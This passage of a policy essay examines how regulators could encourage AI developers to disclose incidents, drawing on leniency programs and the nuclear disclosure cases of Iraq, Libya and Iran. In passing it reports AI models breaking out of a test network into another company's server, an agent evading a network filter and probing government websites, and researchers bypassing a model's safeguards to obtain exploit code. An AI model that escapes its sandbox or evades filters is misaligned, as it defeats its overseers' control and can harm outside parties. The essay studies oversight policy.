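The evidence gives critics of leniency little support. Miller's estimates suggest there were fewer cartels after leniency was introduced, and Toffel and Short found no increase in accidents among companies that had used it. Neither case closely resembles an AI developer deciding whether to skip an evaluation before a launch.

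### What AI laws have copied

AI reporting laws have adopted the short deadlines of these older programs but not their main incentive, reduced penalties for self-reporting. The penalty clauses in California and New York tie the fine to the severity of the violation and don't specify a reduction for developers that report their own. In Europe, Article 99 of the AI Act directs national authorities to consider whether an operator notified them of its own infringement. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, doesn't mention self-reporting, although the Commission must take into account any commitments that a developer made under the code of practice.

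California has borrowed more from aviation. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the risk summaries developers file with the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, which reduces *D* because competitors and customers don't see them. The office collects the reports and the Attorney General brings cases for fines, which resembles the division between NASA and the FAA. But the law allows the office to pass incident reports to other state agencies, so a developer can't assume that prosecutors won't see what it files.

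The law also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving less advanced models, as Data Privacy + Security Insider notes. It doesn't offer them lower penalties for doing so. Lower penalties would make little difference while the maximum fine is $1 million, because a developer that expects to lose $40 million by disclosing would still lose that much if the state waived the entire fine.

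## Assurances that an honest disclosure will not be punished

Even if a regulator waives its own fine, others may still punish a developer for what it reports. If the developer expects to suffer as much for an honest report as for a cover-up, a larger fine for concealment won't change its decision. It also needs an assurance, a credible promise that the threatened punishment will not follow if it complies. Governments have tried to assure countries they suspected of hiding weapons. This failed with Iraq in the 1990s and succeeded with Libya in 2003, although NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader in 2011.

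### Why a credible threat can fail

In May 2017 a virus called WannaCry encrypted the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. The threat was credible, since the files were already locked. But the hackers made little effort to restore the files of people who paid, and after a week only about 300 victims had paid. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that governments make the same mistake in foreign policy, working much harder to make their threats frightening than to convince the target that compliance will spare it. In American national security strategies published since 1987, he counted 13 times as many threats as assurances on average.

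A country already under sanctions gains by disclosing only if

(chance of relief after disclosure − chance of relief without it) × cost of the sanctions > cost of disclosing

Suppose the sanctions cost the government $10 billion and it sees a 5% chance of relief whether or not it discloses. Disclosing then adds nothing to the relief it can expect, and that would still be true if the sanctions cost twice as much.

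Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the assurance less credible. Troops on a border show that a government is willing to invade, but they also suggest that it will invade whatever the target does. Allies make sanctions more painful, but they may also have to agree before the sanctions can end.

A regulator can run into the same problem with a developer. Suppose again that disclosing an incident costs $40 million, that concealment has a 20% chance of being discovered, and that a developer caught concealing bears the $40 million as well as the penalty. With a penalty of $250 million and a 2% chance of penalizing an honest developer, honesty costs $45 million on average and concealment $58 million. The regulator then persuades several other agencies to add their own penalties. The total doubles to $500 million, but the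 agencies judge cases differently, and the chance of penalizing an honest developer rises to 15%. Honesty now costs $115 million on average and concealment $108 million, so the tougher regime gives the developer a financial reason to conceal.

Some governments threaten in bad faith because they want a pretext for war. Pauly focuses more on sincere governments that end up punishing a target that complied, and he gives three reasons why this happens.

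Governments often attach several demands to a single punishment, which can weaken the incentive to meet any one of them. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear weapons program in the 1980s because they expected economic sanctions to continue because of apartheid. The remedy is to give each demand its own punishment, so that a partial concession brings partial relief.

Another problem is that other parties may be able to punish the target on their own. In 1757 a French general allowed the British garrison of Fort William Henry to surrender and leave. His Native allies had joined the campaign for plunder and felt cheated of it by the terms, and some of them attacked the retreating column. A government that wants others to trust its promise of no punishment has to control such parties or keep them out of the negotiation.

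A disclosure can also change the mind of the government that receives it. A president may sincerely intend to lift sanctions, then learn that the weapons program was far larger than anyone thought and decide that no agreement is safe. The government can reduce the target's fear of such a reversal by revealing what the government already knows, so that a confession will contain few surprises.

Pauly counts 21 attempts to coerce countries over their nuclear programs, 15 of which led to some concession. This 71% success rate is about twice the average for threats on other subjects, and he attributes part of the difference to skillful assurances. The count of successes is generous because it includes concessions that later collapsed, and he notes that the rate alone is not evidence for the assurance dilemma. What leaders told their advisers while deciding is better evidence, and the records from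 Iraq are unusually good because Saddam Hussein taped many of his meetings.

### Iraq destroys the weapons and the proof

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and a secret nuclear program when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council immediately imposed sweeping sanctions on a country that imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out, the Council banned these weapons in April 1991, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometers. It kept the sanctions in place until Iraq disarmed. It created a commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the chemical, biological and missile programs, and had the IAEA inspect the nuclear program. In August the Council demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of all these programs.

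Saddam at first ordered his engineers to resume work on enriching uranium. He soon changed his mind and had most of the undeclared weapons destroyed in secret, along with many of the records. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programs, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." At one laboratory, workers stripped the building to its frame and removed the topsoil so that inspectors would find no traces of enriched uranium.

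Iraq destroyed its banned weapons, which made its claim to have none largely correct. But the Security Council had also asked what Iraq had in the past, and Iraq's declarations about that were false. Iraq had also destroyed much of the evidence that could later have shown that the weapons were gone.

Iraqi officials had reason to fear a full confession. The foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, thought it would give the United States a pretext to attack, and it would also make Iraq harder for sympathetic governments to defend. Officials made admissions when inspectors produced evidence, as they did in 1991 about a planned enrichment plant and a nuclear weapons research site. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat." In August 1991 Saddam was already complaining to his advisers that he had given up all his weapons without getting even a piece of bread in return.

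In November 1993, after two years of objections, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its key facilities. According to a later CIA assessment, Iraq's leaders hoped that this would end the sanctions at once. It didn't, partly because Security Council members disagreed about what Iraq had to do. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament, while France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions in stages. The same sanctions were tied to the missile, chemical, biological and nuclear questions, so Iraq gained no relief by resolving only one of them.

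In October 1994 Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait, hoping the UN Security Council would lift the sanctions if he pulled the troops back. He backed down without getting anything. The next year, when Aziz told him that inspectors had new questions about missiles, Saddam objected that if they could reopen the missile file, it had never been closed.

### The defection

In May 1995 Saddam and his advisers discussed what to admit about biological weapons. Aziz wanted to acknowledge the program because France and Russia could not argue for Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Kamil preferred not to reveal that Iraq had loaded biological agents into weapons. He suggested asking specialists how to account for 17 tons of material without mentioning what Iraq had done with it. In July Iraq admitted to a biological program but denied that it had produced usable weapons.

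On August 7 Kamil fled to Jordan, where he talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Within a week an Iraqi official had listed the programs Kamil knew about and noted which ones Iraq had declared. On August 18 a security officer hinted that inspectors should visit Kamil's chicken farm. They found boxes of documents, microfiches and computer disks, which officials had just put there so they could blame him for hiding them. Iraq now admitted that it had filled missile warheads with biological agents and had tried to build a nuclear bomb within months of invading Kuwait.

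The CIA later concluded that this was a real attempt to come clean and that large-scale concealment ended in 1995. Few people outside Iraq believed this at the time. The documents showed that Iraq had deceived inspectors for four years, and it had handed them over only after a defector forced it to. UNSCOM opened an investigation into how Iraq had hidden its programs and asked to enter more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Iraqi officials took the investigation as proof that the inspections would never get the sanctions lifted.

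### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a predicament that Iraq's leaders created for themselves and faced from 1991 to 2003. Continued denial kept the sanctions in place, but each new revelation also made the UN Security Council less likely to lift them. An admission answered one question but also proved that Iraq had lied earlier, which gave inspectors a reason to doubt all its other answers.

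An example with AI developers shows why the inspectors' suspicion was reasonable. Suppose an inspector deals with 100 developers, 20 of which habitually conceal things. In a given year, 60% of the concealers file a correction that contradicts an earlier declaration, and 10% of the honest developers file one because they have found an innocent mistake. The inspector therefore receives 20 corrections, 12 of them (60%) from concealers. Of the 80 developers that file nothing, only 8 (10%) are concealers. A developer that admits an old omission therefore looks much more suspicious than one that keeps quiet, even if the inspector has no wish to punish honesty.

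An amnesty can change both the fine and this inference. If it prompts honest developers to reread their old logs and 60% of them also file corrections, the inspector receives 48 from honest developers and 12 from concealers. A developer that files a correction then has a 20% chance of being a concealer, the same as before anyone filed. This works only if honest developers take part in large numbers, so an inspector would do better to ask all developers to review their old declarations than to invite concealers to confess.

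Iraq had no such cover because it was the only country under this inspection regime. It also waited to disclose its weapons program. A full account in 1991 would have revealed a large program that other governments already suspected because of the war. By 1995, the same account also revealed that Iraq had lied about the program for four years.

### From the last inspections to the last declaration

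After the defection, Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." American officials gave him reason to think so. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and called for a new government in Baghdad. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's regime official policy. Rolf Ekéus, the first head of UNSCOM, later said that his strategy could work only if sanctions could credibly end, and that American leaders could not risk lifting them.

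Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998. Saddam told his advisers that there was nothing left to find, "not even one screw." The inspectors left in December, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for several days. Iraq then had little reason to let the inspectors back in, because it was already under sanctions and had already been bombed.

In November 2002, with an American invasion looming, the Security Council demanded a new declaration and Iraq readmitted inspectors. In December, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which it denied having any banned weapons. The denial was essentially correct, since investigators found no stockpiles or active programs after the invasion. But the declaration did not settle the old questions about what Iraq had made and destroyed. Hans Blix, who now led the UN inspectors, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi search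 for documents and witnesses, but Iraq had deliberately destroyed much of the evidence it needed.

Pauly admits that his theory cannot explain why Saddam let the inspectors return when he had no credible assurance. With an invasion imminent, even a poor chance of avoiding it was probably worth taking. Letting them in didn't help, because President George W. Bush already intended to remove Saddam, as he had told senators in March 2002. In a final ultimatum a year later, Bush demanded that Saddam leave the country, but he said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left.

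### Other explanations for Iraq's behavior

One rival explanation is that Saddam feared for his life. After 1995 the search for hidden documents led inspectors to palaces and to the security services that protected him. Details about those places could help a foreign government bomb them or organize a coup. This fear explains why Iraq kept obstructing visits to particular buildings when it had few weapons secrets left, which disappointment over sanctions alone does not easily explain. It is a weaker explanation for the false declarations of 1991 to 1995. It is also partly a fear of punishment after compliance, because Saddam expected inspectors' access to help his enemies remove him. A government that has fully disarmed could refuse inspection for the same reason.

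Pauly found no new evidence in the Iraqi records for another view, that Saddam deliberately led Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to suspect that he still had the weapons. If he did, it was odd that Iraq gave inspectors boxes of documents in 1995 and searched for proof of disarmament in 2002. Saddam may have welcomed some doubt among his neighbors without having planned it.

Braut-Hegghammer emphasizes that Iraq's leaders could not count on their subordinates to carry out the policy, because officials feared that a disclosure might anger Saddam even when he had authorized it. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, she has also described disputes inside the government over what to disclose and what to deny. Pauly thinks that her account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, because foreign governments failed to recognize that Iraq was being open after 1995. The two arguments are compatible, because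 Saddam gave his officials little reason to disclose honestly even as foreign governments gave him little reason to want them to.

No single explanation covers all twelve years. Pauly considers his own explanation strongest for 1993 to 1998, after Saddam had given up hope of rebuilding the weapons and before the United States openly sought his removal. The recordings support him, since Saddam talked about the futility of compliance in private as well as in public. But they are limited as evidence, because advisers who feared Saddam had a reason to agree with him, and a leader who dislikes inspections may persuade himself that they are pointless.

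### Libya is shown the evidence

Libya had a similar secret and fear, but its adversaries handled them better. It was under UN sanctions for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and under separate American sanctions. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered to end the UN sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects in the bombing. The American sanctions would remain until Libya gave up its banned weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had now seen a concession on one issue bring relief while another dispute continued.

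Qaddafi still kept buying nuclear equipment from the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Secret talks about the weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. The invasion showed Qaddafi what could happen to him, but it also made him worry that the Americans would use an admission against him, as they had used accusations about weapons against Saddam.

Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, kept the talks to a small group. They left out John Bolton, a senior State Department official who opposed compromise with such governments, and didn't tell Israel, which might have demanded harsher terms or attacked.

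In October 2003 American and British agents seized centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya. Bolton, who didn't know about the talks, wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference. CIA director George Tenet stopped him, and two intelligence officers flew to Libya and quietly presented the evidence to its intelligence chief. Within two weeks Libya let in a technical team. Libyan officials talked to the team about missiles and chemical weapons but continued to hide much of the nuclear program.

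On November 20 the CIA gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of their program, along with a friendly message from Bush. When the technical team returned in December, Libyan officials admitted they had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over the designs for a warhead.

Libya had already revealed the most sensitive parts of its program when American soldiers captured Saddam in December, which contradicts the popular account that Qaddafi gave in because of the capture. The capture made him hesitate, and he told Blair on the phone that he feared an American attack if he admitted having the weapons. Blair promised a positive response to a clear statement, and on December 19 Libya announced that it would give up the weapons.

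Libya continued to import equipment for months after the invasion of Iraq, so threats alone did not produce the disclosure. It is harder to tell how much the assurances contributed. Showing Libya the centrifuge parts reduced the risk that a confession would shock its adversaries, but it also made denial useless, because the chance of discovery in the penalty formula had risen to 100% for those parts. Kamil's defection had the same two effects in Iraq. Qaddafi's son later said that his father had trusted the Americans and British more because they did not publicize the seizure, which suggests the assurances mattered. But he said this when Libya was seeking good relations with both countries, and much of the other testimony comes from the officials who negotiated the deal.

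### What happened to Qaddafi

The United States lifted most of its sanctions within two years and restored full diplomatic relations with Libya in 2006. That year, Britain and Libya promised in writing not to use force against each other. Five years later, during an uprising against Qaddafi, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him.

Qaddafi's fate shows that even a written assurance can fail once different leaders face a different crisis. It doesn't show that the original promise was a trick or that anyone attacked him because he had confessed. Participants in President Barack Obama's deliberations recall a debate about protecting Libyan civilians and supporting democracy in the region. According to Pauly, none of the senior officials appears to have mentioned the 2003 agreement. A few younger staff members warned that an attack might convince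 countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons.

It is also unclear whether Qaddafi would have been safer if he had refused. He had no working bomb in 2003 and might never have built one, and refusing could have led to an earlier attack. But the agreement removed any chance that he would have a nuclear weapon in 2011, when one might have deterred the intervention. He gained eight years of better relations in return. A government has no reason to disclose if it expects to be punished immediately, but it may reasonably accept the risk that a promise will be broken years later.

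The intervention in Libya made later assurances harder to believe. In 2018, North Korean officials cited Libya as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons. But the intervention did not rule out later agreements, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program four years after Qaddafi's death.

This case suggests that a regulator should define what its promise covers. A promise not to punish a developer for the break-out it reported is easier to keep than a general promise of good relations. If the developer violates another rule five years later, the regulator can fine it without breaking the promise.

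### A developer with several possible punishers

Pauly's main cases concern governments, so extending his argument to AI developers is an inference. But companies face the same basic problem, because regulators are not the only ones who can punish them for a disclosure. If the developer in the running example reports that its model entered another company's server, the regulator could fine it and the server's owner could sue. Investors could lower their valuation of the company, and foreign governments could open their own investigations.

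Suppose the developer thinks that each of these four has an 80% chance of holding back, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all four hold back is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the regulator promises to hold back and the developer is certain it will keep its word, the chance rises only to about 51%. The developer would be right to consider that promise incomplete, because the other three might still not hold back.

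| Who could punish the developer | What might reassure it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A written promise that names the incident and the conditions | Whether a successor will interpret the conditions in the same way |
| Server's owner and other plaintiffs | A law that caps damages for developers that report promptly | Whether courts will apply the cap, and whether victims get enough |
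| Investors and customers | Confidential filing, or a public finding that the developer fixed the fault | How the market reacts if the incident becomes known |
| Foreign governments | An agreement on how they may use a shared report | Whether each government's courts and prosecutors will respect it |

The regulator can separate its demands without anyone's help. Suppose it refuses to approve a new model until the developer has settled four matters: the break-out, a skipped evaluation, missing computing records and a dispute over training data. If the developer can't afford to settle the dispute, it gains nothing by being honest about the other three. If each matter carried its own penalty, the developer would have a reason to report the break-out even while it fought over the data. The regulator would have to give up some leverage in the dispute to make the other disclosures worthwhile.

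It would then have to close the break-out file once the developer had met the conditions. Pauly cites research finding that armed groups attacked civilians substantially less after the International Criminal Court indicted their members, but returned to their earlier level of attacks when the court did not lift the indictments. Saddam similarly complained that the missile files never closed. New evidence may justify reopening a case, but developers will answer fewer questions if the regulator reopens cases merely because it has thought of more to ask.

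Controlling the other parties is harder. Bush and Blair could avoid telling Israel, but a regulator has to tell the server's owner, who must change a stolen password. The regulator could ask the legislature to limit what the owner can recover from the developer, as Congress limited what victims can recover from cartel members that confess. A fixed payment from the developer would be fairer to the owner than immunity and would still let the developer estimate its costs before reporting. Agencies can also agree in advance on which of them will act, which would help in California, where several may see the same incident report.

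When a developer sells worldwide, a report that earns it leniency in one country may be used against it as a confession in another. Regulators could agree to treat a report to one of them as a voluntary report to all, but few would give up the right to act if the incident harmed their own citizens. The developer's lawyers would therefore base their advice on the strictest country that might obtain the report.

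Showing the developer what the regulator already knows has a serious drawback when the goal is full disclosure, though it looks like the easiest remedy. Iraq generally admitted only what it thought others knew. A developer given the login records from March 4 may submit a declaration that matches them but omits the two failed attempts and the loosened filter.

The regulator could instead reveal part of its evidence and leave the developer unsure about the rest. The CIA did this with its knowledge of Libya's program, repeatedly surprising Libyan officials with how much it had learned. The uncertainty gives the developer a reason to disclose more than the evidence it has seen. But it also revives the developer's fear of confessing to something new, so the regulator would have to promise in advance that leniency covers facts it did not know.

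Revealing evidence can also expose the person who supplied it. The CIA expected that seizing the ship would make Khan suspect an informant in his network. If the regulator's evidence came from an engineer who remembered the loosened filter, the developer might be able to identify the engineer from even a brief summary.

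## Guarantees that a developer may keep operating after disclosure

A developer may trust a regulator to waive its fine and still fear that it will lose permission to train or sell models if it reports honestly. For most frontier developers, that loss would be far more expensive than any fine in current AI law. A guarantee of continued operation is a commitment that a developer may keep operating if it discloses and repairs a problem. Governments have made similar commitments to countries with nuclear programs for more than half a century, and the one they made to Iran has broken down. None of the AI laws described so far offers such a guarantee, although a government order and the companies' own decisions interrupted AI work several times in 2026.

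### Why closure matters more than fines

Let *V* be the value of continued operation, meaning what the owners would lose if the developer had to close for good. Let *s* be the chance that a regulator closes it after it discloses an incident, and *t* the chance of closure after an inspector catches it concealing one. *D*, *F* and *p* are still the cost of disclosing, the penalty for concealment and the chance of discovery. Disclosure is cheaper when

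*D* + *sV* < *p*(*D* + *F* + *tV*)

Suppose the developer's continued operation is worth $10 billion, disclosure costs $40 million, the penalty for concealment is $200 million, and the chance of discovery is 20%. A developer caught concealing pays both the penalty and the $40 million. If regulators also close half of the developers they catch, concealment costs $1,048 million on average, and disclosure is cheaper as long as *s*, the chance of closure after disclosure, is below about 10%. If regulators never close developers for concealment, it costs only $48 million on average, and the developer does better by staying silent if *s* is above 0.08%.

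The table gives the highest value of *s* at which disclosure still pays, for companies of different sizes.

| Value of continued operation | Regulators close no detected concealers | They close half | They close all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1.6% | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| $1 billion | 0.8% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| $10 billion | 0.08% | 10.1% | 20.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.008% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

For a large company, the fine hardly affects whether disclosure is the better choice. That depends mainly on whether *s*, the chance that disclosure leads to closure, is lower than *p* × *t*, the chance that concealment does. For the $10 billion developer, each extra percentage point of *s* adds $100 million to the expected cost of disclosure. A regulator would have to raise the fine by $500 million to offset this, because the developer expects to pay the fine only one time in five.

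The regulator could also try to raise *t*, but a threat to close a large developer may not be believable, because hospitals, banks and government agencies that use its models would suffer too. A developer that considers itself too important to close will estimate that *t* is near zero, and will then need an almost perfect guarantee before it discloses.

However, closure can be temporary or partial. In the example where regulators close half of the concealers they catch, the developer would still gain by disclosing, even if a halt were certain to follow, as long as the halt cost it less than $1,008 million. A regulator can therefore order such a halt after every disclosure without discouraging honesty, provided developers know in advance roughly how much they could lose.

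### What a guarantee can promise

The most familiar kind of guarantee is time to repair. The EPA's Audit Policy gives companies 60 days to correct a violation they have reported. A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, gives a company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it. The law also offers a defense to a company that found the violation through its own adversarial testing. But it deals with harmful uses of AI and would not cover a model that broke out of a test network.

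Sixty days is a long time to keep operating such a model. In the running example, the developer could close the gap in the network filter within a day but might need weeks to search old logs for other intrusions. A guarantee that allows time for repair also has to specify what the developer may do in the meantime.

A regulator could stop only the affected activity. OpenAI adopted an internal rule of this type in August 2026. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could similarly stop the programming tests but let the developer keep selling its older models.

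Developers and regulators may disagree about which activities a fault affects. If a badly configured filter caused it, the tests on that network have to stop, but if the model tends to look for ways out of any network, every use of the model with tools is suspect. A developer therefore has a financial reason to blame the test setup, as Anthropic did in its first account of its own incidents.

If a regulator publishes its restart conditions, a developer deciding whether to report can estimate how long a halt would last. For the break-out, the regulator might require that an inspector test the new filter, that the developer search all its logs since January, and that the model complete a set number of runs without trying to leave the network. But if the conditions are fixed, the developer may train the model to pass that particular test. The regulator could keep some test details secret and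 still publish what it is testing for and how long a decision will take.

A *safe harbour* is a legal rule that protects those who meet stated conditions from liability or penalty. California considered one for AI developers in a state bill, SB 813. In April 2025 the law firm Pillsbury described the bill's original version as a "certification shield." Private organizations designated by the attorney general would have certified AI systems, and the developer of a certified system would have had a defense against certain civil claims.

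The governor signed a much weaker version on September 9, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set the rules for designating "independent verification organizations," and no developer has to hire one to operate. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it may help the developer but doesn't guarantee protection. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

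Even the original bill would have done little about the fear of closure. If a safe harbour removed the entire $40 million cost of disclosure for the $10 billion developer, the highest acceptable value of *s* would rise from 10.1% to 10.4%. Protection from lawsuits is worth more to a small company, or where regulators cannot close a developer and *V* doesn't enter the calculation.

### The right to peaceful nuclear energy

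Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a government that declares a power reactor can expect to keep operating it.

A country may exercise this right only in conformity with the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons. The article doesn't mention enrichment, the most disputed activity, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Iran maintains that its right includes enrichment, but American governments have generally denied that the treaty gives any country a right to enrich.

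In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), but Iran continued to add centrifuges.

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep both of its enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, open after outsiders had exposed them, although only Natanz could enrich uranium. Iran could enrich to 3.67%, compared with roughly 90% for a bomb, and keep up to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years it could run about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest type. Inspectors could visit the plants daily and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The UN suspended its sanctions.

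Permission to enrich uranium meant that Iran had less to lose by declaring its centrifuges honestly. Under a complete ban, declaring a working centrifuge would have meant admitting a violation. The deal let Iran declare 5,000 and keep them, while inspectors measured the material going in and coming out. The same permission also let Iran keep its experienced engineers, so it could expand enrichment quickly if the agreement failed.

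### Iran after the guarantee failed

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was carrying out its commitments. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps. In February 2021 it ended the extra inspections it had accepted under the deal, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60%.

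The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Iran's cooperation depended partly on what it received in return. Iran may also have expanded its program to gain leverage in later talks, and it continued to do so after a new American president offered to negotiate. Iran went from first breaching the 3.67% limit to enriching uranium to 60% in less than two years, which supports critics who thought the deal had left it with too much nuclear capacity.

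The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in bombing its nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and a month later Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. UN sanctions returned later in 2025 after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the nuclear deal. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again.

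Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have not seen the bombed sites since June 2025. On September 9 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any action.

Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where it is. In a November 13 report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. It suggested that Iran let inspectors return gradually.

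Iran has made inspections conditional on its safety. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Russia, China and Iran jointly demanded "convincing guarantees" that nobody would attack Iran's nuclear sites again. On November 15 an Iranian spokesman said that he expected no change in cooperation with the IAEA while the current situation lasted, but that Iran remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty for now (Report's *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA* (2026)). He complained that the attacks had hit sites under IAEA inspection while negotiations were going on.

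Iran's refusal to let inspections resume is hard to interpret. Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan before the first war, but the agency has never inspected it and doesn't know exactly where it is, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Iran could be withholding the location because it fears another bombing or because it is hiding material for a weapon. Since 2025, a precise declaration could also help an attacker choose targets, and a promise of sanctions relief would not prevent that.

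In 2015 Iran accepted inspectors in return for limited enrichment and relief from sanctions. It now also wants protection from attack, so a new guarantee would have to cover more than the one that failed. Similarly, if a regulator closed a developer after promising not to, other developers might want stronger protection, such as a law or a court order, before they disclosed anything.

### The order against Anthropic's models

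On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defending computer networks. Three days later, a US government directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its other models remained available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. With a few days' notice, the company might have found a way to keep serving American users.

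Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the order came after the government learned of their report. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same code.

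Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, gave Congress a somewhat different explanation in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler would not confirm or deny it. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

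The disclosure that played a part came from outsiders, and nothing in either account suggests that the government acted because Anthropic had reported a problem. Anthropic had been fairly open beforehand, but this did not prevent the order. The company had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before the release, and had said publicly that no safeguard was likely to stop every attempt to get around it.

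If an outsider's report can stop a model from operating anyway, other developers may prefer to report a weakness first and bring a repair with it. Or they could decide to give outsiders fewer chances to find weaknesses. Anthropic instead opened a program through which researchers can submit methods of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

On June 26, the government let about 100 American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure resume using Mythos, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised government partners earlier access to important new models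 and prompt notice of significant misuse and bypass methods.

Anthropic promised more disclosure to get its models back on sale. The government did not publish a matching promise about what would happen the next time the company reported a weakness. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a social media post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. But no published standard specified what a model needed for approval.

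Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started to draft a scoring system for methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would score each method on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack requires, and how easily others could find the method. If the government agreed to restrict a model only when a bypass scored above a certain threshold, a developer could report a minor one without fearing a recall. The companies drafting the system make products it would cover, so the government would have reason to set the threshold itself.

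For now, giving the government early access to new models is voluntary under the June executive order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they don't give this access. This threat may persuade developers to take part, but it doesn't guarantee that the government won't stop a model because of what they reveal.

### Developers that stopped their own work

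OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their own work in 2026, for reasons that included the break-outs and the danger of new models.

| What stopped | What prompted it | How work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal access to a model built for long tasks, disclosed July 20 | Failures that earlier tests had missed | OpenAI used the failures to build new tests |
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, announced August 18 | A "Critical" cybersecurity risk in an unreleased model, Astra | OpenAI strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring |
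| OpenAI: its largest planned training run, on hold until August 28 | The same concerns | Smaller runs to check the model's behavior and the safeguards |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments, for several weeks, reported August 31 | A review of its security and alignment work | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, announced by September 25 | An agent that evaded a network filter, or earlier probing of US government websites, depending on the news report | When OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |

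OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the first of these pauses after it had begun. The problem led to the pause, which therefore can't have been a punishment for the later public report.

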